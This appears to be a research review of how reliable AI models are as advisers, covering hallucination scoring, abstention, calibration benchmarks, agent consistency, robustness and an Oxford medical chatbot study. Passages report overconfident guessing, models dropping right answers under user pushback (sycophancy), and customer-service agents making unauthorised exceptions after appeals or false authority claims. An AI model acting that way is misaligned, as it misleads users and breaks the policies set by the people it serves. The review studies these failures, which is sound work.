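The same scoring can discourage developers from making a model more careful. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple precaution on four leading models: answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. This reduced mistakes, but it also lowered all four models' accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 71% to 61%. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. With an open rubric, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty they tried,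 including zero. For the zero penalty, they adapted the precaution to pick the better of the two answers. Competing on open-rubric scores instead of accuracy would therefore give developers a reason to use the precaution rather than leave it out.

### Other explanations for false answers

Kalai and colleagues don't blame scoring alone. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, would make false statements even if its training text contained none. Their argument compares making true statements with sorting true statements from false ones:

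err ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and e is how often it would be wrong if someone used its probabilities to sort statements into true and false. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is as a predictor of text, and learning to predict text tends to make δ small.

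A model can't recognise a birthday it has never seen, so e is large and err must be too. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues think accuracy-based scoring discourages this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations researchers give for why false answers persist. One is a proof by Xu and others that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and decline all others, so a system that is allowed to abstain can avoid false answers. The other explanation is that developers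 train models on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them. If that is a major cause, changing how benchmarks score abstention would not remove it.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate their effects empirically. This criticism seems fair. The arithmetic of guessing is correct, and the SimpleQA results show that guessing can change a ranking, but we still don't know how much of the problem would disappear if benchmarks were scored differently.

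An open rubric also works only if the model can follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

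A high abstention rate may show only that the prompt made abstaining easy. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, abstaining more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and without the precaution, all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

Some models' confidence is a usable guide to whether their answers are right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell as its error rate rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of questions. The model also used this confidence to decide whether to answer. But when given no threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%, which is far too low for most advice about medicines or contracts.

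### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index, measures abstention as well as knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a name. The instructions tell models that abstaining is better than being wrong.

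If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The table shows four of the models tested at launch. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones using these formulas.

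| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave many more wrong answers than Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a higher net score, because it usually abstained instead of answering wrongly. However, the net score can also give a high rank to a model that is useless as an adviser. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models.

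Jackson and colleagues also compared net scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that models with high index scores weren't always factually reliable. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but hallucinated a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked well below the leaders on general tests, had one of the better net scores. These examples show that the index can mislead someone who needs accurate facts, but they don't show how strong the relationship is across all 36 models. The comparison was clean because the index didn't yet include AA-Omniscience. It now does, so some agreement between the two is automatic.

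By early December 2026, scores were much higher. These were the leaders on the current version, according to Artificial Analysis:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 64 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 78% | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 77% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 4% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | LFM3-1.7B, 8% |

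The words in brackets are effort settings. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from launch, but removing easy questions in October 2026 lowered most models' scores, which probably hides some of the progress.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score, which is some evidence that knowledge and good judgement now go together among the top models. But the net score rewards knowledge directly, and the hallucination rates give less support for this. With 79% right and a net score of 67, Claude Fable 5.2 must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. So of the 21% it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to roughly 57% (between 51 and 63%, given the rounding), which is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was much more likely to give no answer when it didn't know.

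### What the hallucination rate measures

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% applies only to the questions it failed to answer correctly, and a user can't tell in advance which those will be. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the share of errors among the questions a model answers from the share among all the questions people submit. For Claude Fable 5.2, about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, leaving aside partial answers, and about 12% of all questions led to a wrong answer.

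A model can also have a low hallucination rate when most of its answers are wrong. Suppose a small model answers 5% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It gives wrong answers to 8% of the remaining 95%, or 7.6% of all questions. It answers 12.6% of the questions in total, and about 60% of those answers are wrong.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If a model gets 50% of questions right, gets 20% wrong and abstains on 30%, its hallucination rate is 40%. If a new version gets 79% right, gets 12% wrong and abstains on 9%, its rate is 57%, although users would see fewer mistakes.

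These shares don't estimate how often people would encounter errors in ordinary use. The test questions are deliberately hard and the model can't look anything up, while most people ask easier questions and many chatbots can search the web. On the other hand, users seldom tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

### Stated confidence

Abstention is a yes-or-no decision, but an adviser can also say how sure it is. In a test of 15 models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked for a percentage with every answer. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds:

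- Spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.
- Facts that the model almost certainly can't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

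Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The difference at the top is too small to support much. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and its Brier score was 0.103, the same to three decimal places as that of Claude Opus 4.6, the model they call best calibrated.

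A human volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was better at telling which answers to trust. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have given a score of 0.208, so the volunteer's varying confidence cut the score by about half. Gemini's varying confidence lowered its score less, from 0.143 to 0.103.

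Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same family and generation. For example, Claude's Opus models beat its Sonnet models at each release. More reasoning effort also generally helped. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, though it was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. But larger models usually know more, which improves a Brier score even if calibration stays the same. Copyright rules also affected some scores, because several models refused to quote from books and the researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

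To separate confidence from knowledge, a tester needs questions on which models do about equally well. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, devised a test called LifeEval that nearly meets this requirement. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at which the person will die and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. American life tables give the true probability. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

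Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, but their calibration varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8%, with an average stated confidence of 53.4% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0%, but its average stated confidence was 79.8% and its ECE was 0.267.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The other six included older and smaller models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, because the reasoning models were only slightly more accurate, this result is better evidence than a Brier score that more capable models can be better calibrated.

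Michael and colleagues found that across their six question sets, models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions but underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On the hardest LifeEval questions, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%.

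Part of this effect could arise even if the model has no special bias on hard questions. If a model's confidence is only a rough signal of its accuracy, confidence will fall less than accuracy as questions get harder. A tester can therefore make the same model look overconfident by choosing hard questions or underconfident by choosing easy ones. A calibration score, like average accuracy, depends on the mix of questions, and someone who asks unusually hard questions may get answers that are both less accurate and more overconfident.

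### Predicting success on open problems

A model can perform very well in a subject and still misjudge which of its problems it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Each had to be one that the model thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 that were already settled or had faulty wording.

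The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, with proofs checked by computer. Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, but the model put its chance of success at 61.7% on average, which implies about 54 solutions, and succeeded only 10.3% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% on every problem.

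The probabilities were more useful for choosing between problems. Discrimination was 0.714, so the model usually gave a higher probability to a problem that it solved than to one that it didn't. It solved four (24%) of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, compared with 7% of the rest. With only nine successes, though, the margin of error on the discrimination figure is about 0.2.

The way the model chose the problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it is. If it considered many conjectures and kept those that looked promising, it would tend to keep the ones whose chances it had overestimated. It is also unknown how accurate its probabilities below 50% would have been. Predicting whether you can prove something is also different from judging whether an answer you have already given is right. Errors in prediction matter to a user who asks an AI whether a project is feasible,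 while errors in judging answers matter more to one who asks for a fact.

### Larger models and further training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The study used questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four options.

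| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy and worsened calibration in all six models. Before post-training, size made little difference to calibration, though the larger Gemma was worse calibrated than the smaller one. Afterwards, the larger model in each family had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), but it was still worse calibrated than the smaller model had been before post-training.

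Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got similar results when they asked the models directly how confident they were. When they presented a model's own answer as if the user had given it, the model's confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on average, depending on how they asked, and calibration improved. Some of the overconfidence is therefore easy to reduce without retraining.

Other evidence points to post-training too. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In Moon's models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on human or automated preferences than at the previous stage. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and others, tests whether models decline to answer many kinds of unanswerable question.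 ffrench-Constant and colleagues report its finding that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining and lead to confident false answers.

That finding is compatible with the good calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval. Every LifeEval question has a best answer and a probability that a model can work out. A model could easily get better at working these out while getting worse at noticing when a question is unanswerable and working harder won't help.

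Calibration therefore probably improves with size among models that have had similar post-training, but post-training can make it much worse. Larger size and post-training both usually raise accuracy. A five-point gain in a new model's average accuracy could therefore come from a larger, better-calibrated model or from further training that made the model more overconfident, and the average would be the same in both cases. Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration, because developers can also use it to teach abstention. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions, which made its accuracy look worse.

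Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be overall. A model that gets 95% of a test right can't overstate its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on average, even if it claims to be certain of every answer. But the limit holds only for the questions on the test. If the same model gets 35% of questions about drug interactions right, it could overstate its accuracy on that subject by as much as 65 points.

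## Whether a model answers the same question equally well each time

A user may also get a different answer by asking again or rewording the question. Suppose models A and B both average 80%. A always gets the same 80% of questions right and misses the rest, while B has an 80% chance of being right on every attempt at any question. If a user asks a randomly chosen question five times, the chance that all five answers are right is 80% for A but only 33% for B (0.8⁵). The chance that at least one is right is still 80% for A but 99.97% for B.

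Outcome consistency expresses this difference as one number. If a model's success rate on question t is pₜ, and there are T questions,

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A question scores 1 if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the model gets it right half the time. Model A scores 1, and model B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Someone who uses an adviser often would probably prefer A, provided they could find out which questions it gets wrong and take those elsewhere. They couldn't do this with B, which has no fixed set of questions it gets wrong. A person with a single question has the same 80% chance of a right answer from either model, but A's mistakes are harder to catch. Kalai and colleagues' precaution of asking twice would help with B. If a user accepts B's answer only when both attempts agree, at least 94% of the accepted answers will be right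 (0.64/0.68). Asking twice wouldn't help with A, which would repeat its mistakes. A would also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asked the same question, so a mistake about a common medicine could mislead thousands of people.

Real models seem to have some fixed errors, as A does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Someone who uses one copy of a model to check another's work therefore can't calculate the chance that both fail by simply multiplying their error rates.

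### Twelve measures of agents

The most detailed measurements come from tests of AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had verified.

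The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They used a language model to check for rule violations and rate how serious each one was. They call all of this "reliability", so their term also covers calibration and safe behaviour.

The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

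| Group | Measure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Same use of time, money and computing | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
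| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task end differently about 8% of the time. At 0.55, they end differently about 28% of the time, nearly as often as for model B. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported lower consistency, from 0.30 to 0.75, before the team corrected a mistake in the formula that gave zero to any task whose five results didn't all match.

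Accuracy doesn't determine consistency. Two agents with an accuracy of about 50% had outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, presumably because it failed most tasks every time.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The groups also moved differently:

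- Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some still did much worse when the instructions were reworded.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation.

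Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to solve a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

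The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is hard to interpret because the two use different scales. Many robustness scores are already close to 1 and can't rise much, while accuracy among these agents ranges from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If reliability kept improving in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

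### One score for reliability

The overall score is itself an average. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. An open review on PREreview objects that the right weights depend on the use, and that related measures may count the same quality twice. It also questions whether a model's stated confidence is a sound basis for measuring predictability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but keeps them separate, and asks testers to set a minimum for them before the runs. For an adviser, this seems better than a single combined score, since high robustness to failing tools doesn't make up for inconsistent answers.

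In the tracker's figures, the correlation between accuracy and reliability depends heavily on how reliability is measured. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with the overall reliability score, but most of this comes from predictability, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.93. The composite measures predictability by the Brier score alone, which tends to improve when a model gets more answers right. Accuracy has a correlation of only 0.54 with the consistency group and 0.31 with robustness, and with so few agents, the correlation with robustness could easily be due to chance. A high average is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent is consistent.

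Rabanser and colleagues also argue that greater capability does not yet remove the need to test reliability separately. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that. Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, as A and B do.

These results apply only partly to answering questions. An agent's small variations add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of runs will go wrong somewhere. A chatbot that answers from memory has fewer chances to go wrong, so its results may vary less. But one that searches the web before answering is doing a task much like those in GAIA. Rewording also hurt results more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a different search.

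The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in word choice where the model allowed it, so agents at ordinary settings may be less consistent than those tested. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stored file or from websites that host the test, and they blocked access to both for the final results.

### Rewording and reordering

The robustness measure for rewording compares average scores under two wordings, so it can miss changes on individual questions. A model that got 80% right with either wording would score a perfect 1, even if it got different questions right each time. A stricter test requires the model to answer every version of a question correctly.

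*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests instructions such as limits on the length of a response. It compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, which requires success on ten closely related versions of an instruction. The next table also shows what reliable@10 would be if a model, like B, had the same independent chance of success on every version.

| Model and type of instruction | Accuracy | Reliable@10 | If like model B |
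|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number of words | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, number of words | 83.1% | 40.0% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, another type | 69.2% | 12.0% | 3% |

A model like A would have lost nothing. Both real models fall between the two extremes. They nearly always follow some instructions, but small changes affect whether they follow others. The average ranks GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B correctly but greatly understates the difference between them, which grows from 13 percentage points to 48. The versions differ slightly in what they require, so this test is harder than one that changes only the wording.

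*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistics for measuring how much an agent's outputs change when only the wording of a request changes. For outputs, it uses U-statistics, which in the simplest case average a comparison over every pair of different runs. This avoids a bias in the simpler formula. With five runs per question, that formula would give model B an average outcome consistency of about 0.49 instead of its true 0.36, because five results often agree by luck.

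On multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can matter too. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and picks the first option on the rest. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, it will score 70% in any order. But if the tester moves each right answer through all four positions and counts a question only if the model gets it right every time, it will score 60%. The ordinary score doesn't reveal the habit, because changing the order changes which questions the model gets right by luck, but not how many.

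*The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, gave models the clues in six different orders and averaged the results. Averaging keeps one lucky order from determining a model's score, but the average alone doesn't show how often the order changed an answer.

Repeating a question can't remove errors that a model makes consistently. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, a study of models from 2023, answers often changed when researchers repeated the same prompt. Even when the researchers kept only each model's preferred answer for each sentence, accuracy still depended strongly on the kind of sentence, so instability wasn't the only problem.

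Extra information in a question can lower accuracy more than a change of wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring lowered the share of correct answers by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points on problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because models will have reached that threshold on some problems by luck.

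The damage was greatest on problems that the models had rated as easy. Their ratings identified the very hardest problems but were otherwise barely related to whether they succeeded. Asking such a model whether a question is easy would therefore tell a user little about whether to trust its answer.

### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a model that passes advanced exams won't fail at simple things. They used 15 older benchmarks that covered arithmetic, logic, reading, tables, common sense and images. Developers regarded most of these benchmarks as solved. Because an error in the answer key could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, the researchers examined every question that any of several leading models had missed, then corrected or removed the faulty ones.

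Many apparent mistakes disappeared. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. But almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark except the simplest arithmetic. Excluding images, the average error rate ranged from 0.75% for OpenAI's o1 at high effort to 11.09% for Mistral Small.

Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". They had to say whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee.

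Some failures followed a pattern, like those of model A. When the researchers asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division even when it was already a whole number. For example, it correctly calculated that 4,422 students would fill 737 six-seat buses, then added another bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Someone who knew these patterns could avoid the failures, but an average score over hundreds of questions doesn't reveal the patterns.

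The study also supports using average scores in one respect, because more capable models made fewer simple mistakes. GPT-4o had an error rate of about 2.4%, compared with 6.9% for GPT-4o mini. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had an error rate of 1.9%, compared with 4.0% for the next largest. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

In an earlier paper, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and others were more pessimistic about size. They argued that larger language models had become less reliable, partly because they still failed on some questions that people found easy. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, is concerned that models' performance doesn't match people's sense of difficulty.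 This means users can't avoid errors by asking only easy questions.

Newer results show that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are related but far from identical. In *The Shared Word*, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three human judges got right and 17.8% of those that all three missed. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three missed, so the judges' failures did not predict its failures well.

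Conversely, a task can be easy for people and almost impossible for a whole group of models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that most people found in a spelling puzzle but that models nearly always missed. For example, people found "illicit" 84.3% of the time, while models missed it 98.3% of the time. These are the study's most extreme cases, and spelling may be unusually awkward for language models. Asking a second model wouldn't help much with shared errors like these.

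### Answers that change when the user objects

In a conversation, the user may object to an answer or reveal which answer they want. A model should correct a mistake when challenged but keep a right answer unless the user offers a good reason to change it. Testers therefore need to measure how often a model corrects wrong answers separately from how often it abandons right ones.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and a tester then replies "I don't think that's right" every time. If the model abandons a tenth of its right answers and corrects three tenths of its wrong ones, its accuracy becomes

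0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

The average has hardly changed, although 14% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. The effect on users also depends on who objects. If people mostly object to right answers they dislike, nearly all the changes will be from right to wrong.

Anthropic found that sycophancy is much more common in conversations about relationships than in requests for guidance overall, which suggests that a model's tendency to abandon right answers varies by topic. But the figures also count undeserved praise, so they don't show how often the model abandoned a right answer.

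In the customer-service tasks of Rabanser and colleagues, a judge checks whether agents make unauthorised exceptions after an emotional appeal, a false claim of authority or a threat to complain. The newest models broke rules of all kinds much less often than older ones. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to advice about a partner or a job, where the person asking doesn't give the model a written policy to follow as an airline does.

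Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model can also become less confident in its own answer when that answer seems to come from the user. To measure how much the user's opinion affects the answers, a tester could ask each question three times in separate conversations: once neutrally, once with the user favouring the right answer and once with the user favouring a wrong one. A model that was right only in the first two cases would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

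### How many trials a low error rate requires

Even a perfect record may not be long enough to show that a model is safe to rely on. If a model's true error rate is q, its chance of making no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A model that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still have an error rate as high as about 1%. If it made one mistake, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%. In Vendrow and colleagues' study, o1 at high effort made no mistakes on the 150 easiest arithmetic problems. By itself, this shows only that its error rate on such problems was probably below 2%.

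Rabanser and colleagues think that in high-stakes work without human supervision, unpredictable failures would stop mattering only if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing that a model is this accurate would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. Most benchmarks are much too small for even the lower figure.

The rule is less accurate when the model has answered a question only a few times. If it answers one question correctly five times in a row, its error rate on that question could still be as high as 45%.

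A tester also learns little about other questions by repeating the same one. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks give 825 results but still cover only 165 tasks, and for a model like A the four extra runs would add no information. A tester who can make 3,000 attempts and wants to bound the overall error rate should ask 3,000 different questions, drawn at random from those that users ask. Even then, the limit of 0.1% would apply only to the whole mix. If 1% of the questions were about drug interactions, the test would include about 30 of them, and a perfect score on those would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%.

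## What happens when people use the answers

A benchmark gives a model a complete question and scores its reply. Someone who wants advice has to decide what to mention, answer any follow-up questions, understand the reply and decide whether to believe it. Useful information can get lost at each step. Suppose users give enough detail 80% of the time, the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, and users understand and accept a correct answer 70% of the time. If all three are necessary, about half of conversations end with the user accepting a correct answer (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). A model that always answered correctly when given enough detail would raise this to 56%. If the original model instead wrote more clearly, and users understood and accepted 90% of its correct answers, it would rise to 65%.

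Users can also do better than the model alone by catching its mistakes. Kane's last inference, from good answers to useful advice, therefore needs evidence from people using the models.

### The Oxford medical study

In the most detailed experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that each scenario suggested.

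Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted a participant's list as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

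The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models suggested in conversations with participants.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

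Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

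Participants often left out information the models needed. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models read the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

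Even more was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. At most about half of the conversations in which a model suggested a relevant condition led the participant to name one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named 1.33 on average, and 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", so better calibration might have helped this person.

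The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

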